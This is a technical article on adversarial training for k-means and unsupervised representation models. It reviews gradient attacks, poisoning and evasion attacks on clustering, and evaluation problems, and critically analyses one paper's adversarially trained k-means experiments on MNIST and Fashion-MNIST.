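# Adversarial training for clustering and representation models that learn without labels

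## Adversarial examples and adversarial training, with and without labels

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model less sensitive to small, deliberate changes in its inputs. During training, an algorithm alters examples to mislead the model in its current state, and the model learns from the altered examples. Researchers developed the method in the 2010s for classifiers, which learn from examples that people have labelled. For example, a picture of a cat comes with the label "cat", and the classifier is wrong if it outputs anything else.

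Many models learn without labels, including clustering algorithms, which sort items into groups, and encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use. Without labels to define the right answer, it isn't obvious what counts as fooling such a model or what a defence should keep constant. There is also little research on these defences. Mohus and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, reviewed 86 papers on attacks on such models and found few defences apart from differential privacy, which protects the people in the training data but doesn't make the model's outputs more stable.

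### Clustering and representation learning

The best-known clustering algorithm is k-means. Given points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ (an image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point with 784 coordinates) and a number of clusters $k$ that the user picks, k-means looks for $k$ centres, or centroids, $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j}\ \|x_i-\mu_j\|^2$$

The algorithm alternates between assigning every point to its nearest centroid and moving every centroid to the average of the points assigned to it. Neither step can raise the sum, so the algorithm converges, but the result depends on where the centroids started. The cluster of a new point $x$, written $g(x)$, is the index of the final centroid nearest to it.

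Distances between raw pixels are often a poor guide to meaning, because two photographs of the same dog may differ in nearly every pixel. Representation learning therefore trains a neural network, the encoder $h$, to turn an input $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, its embedding, so that similar inputs have nearby embeddings. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer, which forces it to compress the input. Contrastive learning takes two altered copies of one image, such as a crop and a recoloured version, and trains the encoder to give them similar embeddings while keeping the embeddings of other images apart. Deep clustering combines such a network with a clustering step, and usually gives each image a probability for every cluster.

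### How an attacker builds an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input $x' = x+\delta$ that is very close to a genuine input $x$ but causes the model to give a wrong output. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such examples for image classifiers by searching for hardly perceptible changes that maximised the network's error. The same changes also misled a second network trained on a different part of the data. The definition has barely changed since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with much the same one.

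The attacker must keep the perturbation small enough that $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. The limit also depends on which norm measures the perturbation. Attacks on images mostly use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, while the Euclidean norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ is straight-line distance.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

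$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ for the true label. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output for $x$ departs from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, and the sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative. Each pixel therefore moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

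Goodfellow and his colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small perturbations matter. If the output is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels and the average weight has size $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. No pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, but the shift in the output grows with the number of pixels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an FGSM attack with $\varepsilon=0.25$ (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images.

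One step along the gradient is a crude way to climb a curved surface. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated it in small steps, a method that now goes by the name of iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM:

$$x^{0}=x,\qquad x^{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big\}$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the superscript $t$ counts the attack iterations. After each step, the clipping function keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid range. Kurakin et al. changed each pixel by 1 per step on a scale from 0 to 255, and their rule gives 20 iterations for $\varepsilon = 16$.

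Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves a point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget this projection is the same thing as clipping. The practical difference from I-FGSM is that PGD usually starts from a random point in the region, and an attacker can restart it many times. For several test images Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which is why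 PGD became the usual yardstick for classifiers. It is a conjecture about attacks on a loss with a label in it, though, and nothing in their experiments bears on clustering.

### Adversarial training, and where the label enters

Goodfellow and his co-authors also trained on the examples they had generated. They gave equal weight to the loss on the clean and FGSM versions of each image, and continually regenerated the FGSM versions as the model changed. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise. The effects of random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out, so noise rarely makes an image harder to classify.

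Mądry and colleagues put the idea into a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most while the parameters $\theta$ are fixed. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average of this worst-case loss over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal D$. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the network on the perturbed images.

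In this formula, the attacker uses the label $y$ to find a perturbation that makes the prediction wrong, and the learner uses it to correct the prediction. Even in supervised training, no human has labeled $x+\delta$. The method copies the label of $x$ to every point within the budget, which assumes that such a small change can't alter what the picture shows. Unsupervised learning can do the same copying, so it lacks only the label of the clean point $x$.

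A later loss loosens the dependence on labels further. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a method called TRADES. For two classes, with $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$ and a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the predicted class, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\{\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big\}$$

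The loss $\phi$ is small when its argument is large and positive. The left-hand term is therefore small when the score agrees with the label, and the right-hand term is small when the scores for the clean and perturbed inputs have the same sign, regardless of the true label. A smaller $\lambda$ gives the right-hand term more weight but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. With many classes, the usual version compares the class probabilities $p_\theta(x)$ and $p_\theta(x')$ by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

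The label appears only in the accuracy term of TRADES. The robustness term rewards stability, which is well defined even for a model that has never seen a label. That term is not enough on its own, because a model that gives the same output for every input is perfectly stable. In a toy example from Zhang and colleagues, as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the best solution tends towards a classifier that labels every input positive. Labels prevent this collapse in TRADES, so a method without them needs another safeguard, perhaps the k-means objective or the rule that different images must have different embeddings.

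### What can stand in for the label

One possible substitute for the true label $y$ is the model's own cluster assignment. *DeepFool* (2015) defined a classifier's robustness at a point as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its estimated label, without reference to the true one. Omari, Kim and Montague (2024) applied this idea to clustering in *Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification with k-means*. They define an adversarial example against a clustering model $g$ as a minimally changed input $x+\delta$ with $g(x+\delta)\neq g(x)$. In the min-max objective, $g(x)$ can then replace $y$.

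For k-means, we can calculate exactly how large a perturbation must be to change a point's cluster. Take two centroids at $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$ and a point at $(1.5,0)$. The boundary between the clusters is the line where the first coordinate is 2, halfway between the centroids. The point belongs to the cluster at the origin and lies 0.5 from the boundary. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 cannot change its assignment, but one with a budget of 0.6 can move it to $(2.1,0)$, which is 2.1 from its old centroid and 1.9 from the other, so it changes cluster.

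In general, a point $x$ in cluster $i$ lies at a Euclidean distance of

$$\frac{\|x-\mu_j\|^2-\|x-\mu_i\|^2}{2\,\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|}$$

from its boundary with cluster $j$. The numerator shows how much better the current centroid fits than the rival one. A step straight towards the boundary shrinks it at a rate of $2\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|$ per unit of distance, hence the division. In the example this gives $(6.25-2.25)/8=0.5$. With more than two clusters, the smallest such distance over all rivals $j$ is the budget at which the assignment first gives way.

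That formula is for a Euclidean budget. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the norm in the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, which can be much larger. If two centroids of 28-by-28 images differ by the same amount in all 784 pixels, the change needed per pixel is 1/28 of the Euclidean distance to the boundary. As in the argument about weighted sums, many tiny changes add up, and k-means, whose boundaries are flat, has no protection against this.

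The reference $g(x)$ may be wrong. If the clustering has put a cat in the dog cluster, training that keeps it there reinforces the mistake.

The targets can also come from a surrogate, a separate network $f$ whose output approximates the clustering. The output $f(x)$ replaces $y$, and the attacker follows the gradient of $f$. Surrogates are useful mainly because most clustering algorithms are not differentiable, so gradient attacks don't apply to them directly, as Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020) point out in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*. A cluster assignment is constant almost everywhere and jumps at the boundaries between clusters. Omari and colleagues describe training a surrogate on the outputs of the clustering model, but in their experiments they attacked a ready-made digit classifier using the true labels, so their results don't test the label-free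 version. Semi-supervised learning uses a second model in a similar way. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) includes a form of TRADES in which an ordinarily trained model supplies the targets for unlabelled images.

An attack on k-means doesn't strictly need a surrogate. The difference of squared distances in the formula above changes smoothly with $x$, and its gradient points along the line between the two centroids. An attacker who knows the centroids can therefore compute the best direction of attack from them. A transfer attack, which builds examples on the surrogate and uses them on the clustering model, can at best equal this direct attack.

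Contrastive learning suggests using the image's identity in place of a label instead. Each image is treated as its own class, and the correct answer for an altered copy is the image it came from. An attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the embedding of one copy more similar to those of other images than to that of the other copy of the same image. The contrastive loss guards against collapse because it penalizes an encoder that maps every image to the same point. But it also pushes apart two different photographs of cats, which a later user may well want together.

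Finally, the embedding of the clean image can serve as the reference. The attacker maximises $\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|$, and the encoder is trained to keep it small. This requires neither clusters nor pairs of images, so it suits an encoder that somebody else has already trained. The squared distance is at its minimum when $\delta=0$, so its gradient there is zero and the attack has to start from a randomly shifted point. The same is true of the stability term in TRADES with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the reference $h(x)$ comes from the network in training, the encoder can satisfy the objective by shrinking all its embeddings towards a single point. Using a frozen copy of the original encoder for the reference prevents this.

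### Attacks on the data and attacks on new inputs

An attacker can interfere with clustering through poisoning or evasion. In poisoning, the attacker adds or alters points in the dataset before the algorithm clusters it. In evasion, the attacker alters a new input after clustering has finished, so that the fixed model assigns it to the wrong cluster.

The early work was about poisoning. In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) argued that because clustering has no test phase, an attacker can only manipulate the data being clustered. They studied single-linkage clustering, which joins two groups according to the distance between their closest members, so a few points placed as bridges between groups can easily disrupt it. In one experiment, they clustered 990 images of the digits 0, 1 and 6. Once the attacker controlled 0.2% of the data,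 roughly two images, the number of clusters rose from three to the permitted maximum of 100. Points injected at random did not have this effect, and the algorithm put each of them in its own cluster.

Biggio and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect methods based on averages, such as k-means, to resist poisoning better, but they didn't test this. In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019) later proved that moving a single point can make k-means assign other, untouched points to a different cluster. Suppose, with the centroids from before, that the cluster at the origin has ten members and the attacker moves one of them from $(1.5,0)$ to the other centroid at $(4,0)$. The average of the remaining nine shifts to about $(-0.17,0)$, the boundary moves from 2 to about 1.92, and an untouched point at $(1.95,0)$ now falls on the other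 side. With 10,000 members, the boundary would move by less than 0.0001. So the expectation looks sound for large clusters when a single point is poisoned, but much less so for small clusters.

Evasion became a practical question once people began to reuse fitted clustering models on new data. In *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) argued this for deep clustering, where the network stays frozen after training. Their attacker queries the model for the cluster probabilities $M_i$ of a clean image $x_i$, then looks for a perturbation within the budget that moves the new probabilities as far as possible from $M_i$. The model's output on the clean image thus serves as the label, and Chhabra et al. explicitly assume that these outputs are mostly correct.

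Adversarial training suits evasion attacks. In the min-max objective, the model's parameters are fixed while the attacker searches, and the attacker can only choose inputs within $\varepsilon$ of genuine ones. In poisoning, the attacker acts first and the algorithm then fits the altered data, which may include injected points far from any genuine point. Training a model to keep its outputs stable around trusted images doesn't teach it which images to trust. Adversarial training of a clustering algorithm even slightly resembles poisoning, since the defender deliberately adds altered points to the data and they shift the centroids as any other points would.

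### Scoring a clustering and testing a defence

Clustering models train without labels, but researchers almost always evaluate them on labeled datasets, such as MNIST. Because cluster numbers are arbitrary, researchers have to match clusters to classes before they can measure accuracy.

Under a majority vote, each cluster takes the most common class among its members, and several clusters may take the same class. Under one-to-one matching, each class gets at most one cluster, and the evaluator picks the pairing that gives the highest score. Clustering accuracy (ACC) is the share of items whose cluster, after matching, agrees with their label. For example, if 100 cats and 100 dogs are split into clusters of 60 cats, 40 cats and 100 dogs, a majority vote gives an accuracy of 100%, while one-to-one matching gives 80% because it can use only one of the two cat clusters. Majority-vote accuracy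 tends to rise with the number of clusters, and with one item per cluster it is always 100% on the items used to assign the classes. Omari and colleagues used a majority vote with 856 clusters for ten classes, so their accuracies aren't comparable with those of deep clustering models that have one cluster per class.

When there are many clusters, an attack can also change an input's cluster assignment without reducing accuracy, so whether it succeeded depends on which of the two is measured. For example, a perturbed "7" may cross into a neighbouring cluster that also consists mainly of sevens.

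Normalised mutual information (NMI) avoids matching altogether. It measures how much knowing an item's cluster tells about its class, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything):

$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{I(C;Y)}{\sqrt{H(C)\,H(Y)}}$$

where $I(C;Y)$ is the information that clusters $C$ and classes $Y$ share, and $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each on its own. Some authors divide by a different average of the two entropies. NMI has a blind spot under attack: if an attacker sent every cat to the dog cluster and every dog to the cat cluster, NMI would still be 1. ACC would catch the swap only if the evaluator fixed the matching on clean data beforehand.

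Work on classifiers shows that a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. A fixed test uses inputs that were perturbed once, often using an undefended or surrogate model. An adaptive attack targets the defended model itself and takes its defence into account. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their trained networks directly, robust accuracy was 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Under transfer attacks, which use inputs built on another model, the same networks scored more than 95% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10.

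Even with direct access to a network, an attack can fail if it relies on gradients that the defence has made unreliable. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes this as gradient masking, where a network trained against FGSM can look safer against attacks that use its own gradients than against examples transferred from another model. The 2014 results already contain a small sign of this. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without, yet the adversarially trained network erred on 17.9% of the FGSM examples built on itself and 19.6% of those built on the original network.

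RUC, a deep clustering method that uses adversarial training, passed tests with FGSM and its iterated form. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra later trained an attack specifically against RUC, and it reduced the method's clustering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.90 to 0.33.

An adaptive test of a model trained without labels must also choose the right target. If a defence trains the model to keep its embeddings stable, an attack that tries to move them only repeats the training task. Users rely on the final cluster assignment or the output of a classifier built on the encoder, and a small shift of the embedding in the wrong direction may change either. The attack should therefore target that final output, and the evaluator can use true labels to build it even if the defender had none.

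## How adversarial training is applied to k-means

Omari and colleagues alter only the data that k-means receives. Their algorithm first fits k-means to clean images, then repeatedly replaces some of them with perturbed versions and refits, using increasingly strong perturbations.

### The algorithm line by line

The inputs are a training set $\mathcal D$, the number of clusters $k$, the adversarial proportion $\eta$, a surrogate model $f$ and the number of training rounds $\beta$.

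1. Choose $k$ starting centroids with k-means++, a seeding rule that favours images far from the centroids it has already picked.
2. Draw a random share $\eta$ of the images. Call this set $A$ and the rest $B$.
3. Fit k-means to all the clean images.
4. In round $s$, for $s=1,\dots,\beta$, set the budget to $\varepsilon=s/\beta$.
5. Run I-FGSM on every image in $A$ against the surrogate $f$, with that budget. Call the results $A'$.
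6. Refit k-means to $A'$ and $B$ together, starting from the previous round's centroids.
7. After round $\beta$, return the centroids.

The draw in step 2 happens only once, so with the default $\eta=1/2$ and 60,000 training images, the algorithm perturbs only the same 30,000 images in every round, each time starting from the clean versions.

With the default $\beta=40$, the budget grows by only 0.025 per round, so a perturbed image moves little between refits and most images should stay nearest to the centroid they already had. A single jump to $\varepsilon=1$ could scatter the members of one cluster over many others. Each round also starts from the centroids of the previous round, which Omari and colleagues call continuous learning. The result of k-means depends on where the centroids start, so a fresh random start in every round would lose what earlier rounds achieved.

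Each refit uses only the current round's data. If k-means converges in the last round, the final centroids fit a mixture of clean images and images perturbed at $\varepsilon=1$, and the milder perturbations from earlier rounds affect only where that last refit starts. This may matter, because Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that networks trained with one fixed $\varepsilon$ became robust only to that value. They also replaced half of each training batch with perturbed images, but they drew a new $\varepsilon$ at random for every image, whereas the k-means schedule never mixes different non-zero values of $\varepsilon$ in one training set.

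The k-means objective doesn't require a perturbed image and its clean original to share a cluster. Suppose class A sits at 0 on a line and class B at 4, and an attack moves points by 2.5 towards the other class. Perturbed A points land on 2.5 and perturbed B points on 1.5. If the attack perturbs half of each class, k-means with two clusters places the centroids at 0.75 and 3.25. The boundary between the clusters is still at 2, as it was for the clean data, so every perturbed point is still on the wrong side.

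With four centroids, one can settle on each group. If the majority vote counts perturbed points, it assigns the centroid at 2.5 to A and the one at 1.5 to B, and accuracy is perfect on both clean and attacked points. But a weaker attack, which moves an A point by only 1.5, now puts it exactly on a B centroid. The model is fitted to one particular attack, and its boundaries are closer to the clean data than before, since the nearest one to the A points is now at 0.75.

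Omari and colleagues used 856 clusters for ten classes, which easily allows solutions of this kind. They attacked the test images only at $\varepsilon=1$, the value used in the last training round, so their results can't rule such solutions out.

### The surrogate and the experimental set-up

I-FGSM needs a gradient, which k-means assignments don't provide, so Omari and colleagues attacked a neural classifier and relied on the perturbations transferring to k-means. The classifier was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network, which they trained on labelled MNIST digits.

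They used the same network, without training it on clothing, to build the attacks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The attacks still worked against k-means, and they call this a surprising example of transfer between datasets. As far as they know, nobody had previously used a supervised surrogate against an unsupervised model.

The surrogate network stays fixed throughout, so the perturbed images don't depend on what k-means has learned. In the min-max objective, the attacker instead responds to the model's current state. The test attacks also come from the surrogate, so the experiments measure how robust the centroids are to further perturbations of the kind used in training, and they include no adaptive attack.

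Both datasets have 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Omari and colleagues chose $k=856$ by the elbow method, which looks for the point after which adding clusters reduces the k-means sum only slightly. That makes about 70 training images per cluster, of which about 35 are perturbed at the default $\eta$. They set the step size of I-FGSM to $\varepsilon/4$, so four steps in the same direction reach the maximum perturbation, $\varepsilon$. They used their software's default number of attack iterations, which they don't state. They ran every experiment 30 times and averaged the results.

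A majority vote then assigned each of the 856 clusters to one of ten classes. The paper doesn't specify which images' labels were counted, and the choice could affect the measured accuracy. If the labels came from the 10,000 test images, each cluster has only about 12 of them on average, and a vote among so few will inflate the accuracy. If a separate vote was taken on the perturbed test images, accuracy also won't drop when an attack moves a whole group of images together into another cluster.

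### What a budget of 1 means

How much $\varepsilon=1$ lets the attacker change depends on the pixel scale, which Omari and colleagues describe only as "0 to 255 normalised". They probably divided the pixel values by 255 to get a range of 0 to 1. If so, the attacker can change any pixel to any value, and could turn a "7" into a perfect "1". Goodfellow and his co-authors used $\varepsilon=0.25$ on the same digits.

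On this scale, a budget of 0.5 is enough to defeat any model, because the attacker can make all the images identical by setting every pixel to 0.5. Accuracy would then be at most the share of the largest class, about 11% on the MNIST test set. Under the attack at $\varepsilon=1$, even the undefended clustering kept roughly four times that accuracy. The transferred I-FGSM attack was therefore much weaker than the budget allows, and high accuracy against it is little evidence of robustness to other attacks of the same size.

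Other readings are possible but less natural. If the pixels ran from 0 to 255, a budget of 1 would be a single grey level, which could hardly have halved the accuracy of k-means, as the attack did. "Normalised" might also mean that the pixels had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On MNIST, a budget of 1 would then be about 0.31 of the full pixel range, a strong but conventional attack, and the argument about grey squares would not apply.

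### How far the method is unsupervised

Fitting k-means requires only images, not labels, and returns centroids. The elbow method doesn't need labels either. The majority vote uses labels, but only to score the result.

The attack's use of labels is more serious because it shapes the training data. Omari and colleagues trained the surrogate on labelled digits, then used each image's true label to perturb it. By default, half of the images in every refit have therefore been changed in a way that depends on their class. Someone with only unlabelled images couldn't run the version they tested.

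Perturbations built from labels can also reveal those labels, which Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. After training on FGSM examples, their networks scored higher on perturbed images than on clean ones. They concluded that a one-step attack using the true label makes a simple, predictable change, which the network learns to recognise. The effect vanished with iterative attacks, which is some evidence that I-FGSM avoids it. This may not hold for the k-means experiments, however, because they use one fixed surrogate for both training and testing, whereas Kurakin and colleagues attacked a network that changed as it trained.

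Fashion-MNIST is the more doubtful case. Both datasets number their classes from 0 to 9, and trousers are class 1. If the attack used the clothing labels, as the paper's description implies, it pushed every picture of trousers away from what the network classifies as the digit 1. The digit has little to do with trousers, but the attack would still have altered all these pictures with the same aim, and k-means could group them by what the changes have in common. Omari and colleagues didn't test for this. A simple check would be to replace the true label with the surrogate's own prediction. The documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module, part of the software they used, lists this as the default for several related attacks, to avoid label leaking.

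Omari and colleagues propose both label-free substitutes described earlier, the cluster index $g(x)$ and the output $f(x)$ of a surrogate trained on the clustering, but they tested neither. Using $g(x)$ requires a clustering model with an accessible loss. For this option, they suggest adapting an evolutionary attack, which needs no gradient because it tries many changes and keeps the most effective ones. They call their experiments a special case of the method and say it does not matter whether the surrogate is a ready-made classifier, because attacks transfer so well.

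If the surrogate were instead trained to predict the 856 cluster indices, an attack on it would succeed by causing any change of cluster, even one that left the digit class unchanged. The surrogate would also go out of date as the centroids moved, unless the algorithm retrained it between rounds.

### Attacks computed from the centroids

An attacker who knows the centroids can do without a surrogate altogether. Once the vote has given each centroid a class, the model is what Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, call a nearest prototype classifier: a new image takes the class of its nearest centroid. They showed how to compute the smallest perturbation that changes this class exactly. For an image $x$ and a centroid $\mu_j$ of another class, the problem with an $\ell_\infty$ budget is

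$$\min_{x'\in[0,1]^d}\ \|x'-x\|_\infty\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-\mu_j\|_2\le\|x'-\mu_i\|_2\ \text{ for every centroid } \mu_i \text{ of the class of } x$$

The constraints require $x'$ to be at least as close to $\mu_j$ as to any centroid of its own class, so a move from one cluster of sevens to another doesn't count as a change of class. Squaring both sides of each constraint cancels the $\|x'\|^2$ terms and leaves a linear condition, so the whole problem is a linear program that standard software solves efficiently. The smallest answer over all $\mu_j$ is the budget at which the assigned class can first change.

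With 856 centroids spread evenly over ten classes, this requires about 770 linear programs per image, though Voráček and Hein skip most of them by using lower bounds that are quick to compute. The same calculation would give the worst-case accuracy of adversarially trained k-means at any $\varepsilon$, without a surrogate, but Omari and colleagues don't report it. Their surrogate makes more sense as part of a general approach, which they hope to extend to other unsupervised methods whose boundaries are harder to calculate.

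A later application does attack the centroids directly. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening*, studied a simulated network in which k-means sorts computing tasks by five features, such as data size and tolerated delay, and sends each cluster to a suitable machine. The attacker probes the system with fake requests to find the boundaries. It then uses PGD to move demanding tasks into clusters that weaker machines serve, by minimising

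$$\|x'-\mu_j\|^2-\tau\,\|x'-\mu_i\|^2$$

where $\mu_i$ is the original centroid, $\mu_j$ is the target and $\tau=1/2$. The gradient follows directly from the two centroids.

Salmi and Bogucka's defence used the cluster index in place of the label and trained on PGD perturbations designed to change it. The attack had raised the share of tasks that missed their deadline or exceeded their error limit from 6% to 38%, and the defence brought it back to 6%. This is a tested, label-free version of adversarial training for k-means, but the description has gaps. The training loss needs a probability for each cluster, and they don't explain how they get one from k-means, which only assigns each point to its nearest centroid. They also don't give the proportion of adversarial examples or report whether the attacker probed the hardened system again before attacking it.

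### Convex clustering as a bilevel problem

In all these methods, the attacker perturbs inputs while the clustering model stands still. Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, instead let the attacker anticipate how the clustering will respond to altered data. In the terms used earlier, this is poisoning. They studied convex clustering, which gives every point $x_i$ a centroid $u_i$ of its own and solves

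$$\min_{u_1,\dots,u_n}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|u_i-x_i\|^2+\gamma\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,\|u_i-u_j\|$$

The left-hand sum keeps each centroid near its point, and the right-hand sum pulls the centroids together. Points whose centroids coincide form a cluster. The weights $w_{ij}$ and the strength $\gamma$ are fixed in advance. Unlike k-means, this problem has exactly one solution, so any change in the clusters comes from the data, not the initialization.

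Write $C(X)$ for the clustering that this problem yields on a dataset $X$. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ U\big(C(X+\Delta),\,C(X)\big)$$

where $U$ measures how much two clusterings differ. To evaluate a single candidate $\Delta$, the attacker has to solve the whole clustering problem again, which makes the problem bilevel. A companion version looks for the smallest $\Delta$ that achieves a given amount of damage.

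Zheng and Li also derived conditions under which the clusters can't change. Their example has four points at 0, 2, 10 and 14, with all weights equal to 1 and clusters {0, 2} and {10, 14}. If only the point at 10 moves, the clusters stay the same as long as it remains between 8.8 and about 22.7. That range assumes a suitable $\gamma$ for each position. With $\gamma$ fixed at 2.5, the conditions guarantee the same clusters only between 9 and 19.

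The case study used one measurement from each of 100 flowers in the Iris dataset and shifted the first five values by the same amount. The clusters stayed the same for shifts between −1.15 and 4.30. At 4.30, six flowers changed cluster at once. Among shifts of magnitude 7 or less, −6.45 did the most damage, changing the cluster of 52 flowers. The damage rises in steps, with flat stretches between them.

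These flat stretches cause the same difficulty that led Omari and colleagues to use a surrogate. On all three datasets in the study (Iris, Seeds and Wine), a standard gradient-based solver found less damaging attacks than a plain search through evenly spaced shifts. On Iris, the solver reached a damage score of 4,470, while the plain search reached 4,974. The plain search is feasible only because the attacker controls a single number. It would be infeasible with a separate perturbation for each of 784 pixels in thousands of images. Zheng and Li assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model and didn't train a defence.

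## Proportion of perturbed images and number of training rounds in k-means

Omari and colleagues varied both the share η of training images that the algorithm perturbs and the number of rounds β over which the budget rises to 1. They measured every reported robust accuracy with the same transferred I-FGSM attack at $\varepsilon=1$.

### One round with different proportions

With β = 1, the algorithm fits k-means to the clean images, perturbs a share η of them at full strength and refits once.

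| η | Clean images left in training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 30,000 | 89.9% | 73.3% | 77.6% | 67.4% |
| 2/3 | 20,000 | 89.1% | 74.3% | 77.2% | 69.1% |
| 5/6 | 10,000 | 88.7% | 78.4% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 41.5% | 73.9% | 17.5% | 62.4% |

Without defence, k-means has a clean accuracy of about 92% on MNIST and 79% on Fashion-MNIST, and a robust accuracy of 43% and 38%, respectively. A single round at η = 1/2 therefore brings most of the improvement. Raising η from 1/2 to 5/6 adds 5.1 points of robust accuracy on MNIST and 3.5 on Fashion-MNIST, but lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 and 1.6 points.

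Removing the last 10,000 clean images, however, lowers clean accuracy by 47 points on MNIST and 58 on Fashion-MNIST, and lowers robust accuracy too. Results also vary most between runs at this setting. Omari and colleagues tested no proportions between 5/6 and 1, so we don't know how few clean images would be enough to prevent the drop.

The 10,000 clean images might be enough because a group of them far from every centroid adds a lot to the sum that k-means minimises. With 856 centroids available, the algorithm can place some among the clean images even when those are a small minority. This explanation is a guess, since the paper doesn't describe where the centroids ended up.

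The bottom row is also odd because the model is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues tracked the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy in classifiers and noted that it should never exceed 1 for a successful attack, since the attack would then be helping the model. Here the ratio is 1.8 on MNIST and 3.6 on Fashion-MNIST.

An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy against the best possible attack can't be higher than clean accuracy. The model trained with η = 1 and β = 1 has a clean accuracy of 41.5% on MNIST and 17.5% on Fashion-MNIST, but its accuracy in the fixed I-FGSM test was 73.9% and 62.4%. For this model at least, the test therefore overstates worst-case accuracy by more than 30 points on MNIST and more than 40 on Fashion-MNIST.

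A clean accuracy of 17.5% is close to the 10% expected from guessing, as Fashion-MNIST has ten classes of equal size. Clean images may be landing in clusters that got their class from perturbed images of another kind of clothing. Alternatively, nearly all the clean images may fall into a few clusters, where a majority vote gives every image in a cluster the same class. Which explanation is right depends partly on which images' labels counted in the vote, and the paper doesn't specify this.

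### Forty rounds instead of one

During runs with the default η = 1/2 and β = 40, robust accuracy rose from 43% to 80% on MNIST and from 38% to 74% on Fashion-MNIST. Clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 90% on MNIST and from about 79% to 78% on Fashion-MNIST. The table compares the results at the end of these runs with those from a single round.

| Dataset | η | Robust, β = 1 | Robust, β = 40 | Clean, β = 1 | Clean, β = 40 |
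|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1/2 | 73.3% | 80% | 89.9% | about 90% |
| MNIST | 1 | 73.9% | 84% | 41.5% | curve only |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1/2 | 67.4% | 74% | 77.6% | about 78% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 62.4% | 75% | 17.5% | curve only |

At η = 1/2, the longer schedule raises robust accuracy by about 7 points on both datasets and barely changes clean accuracy.

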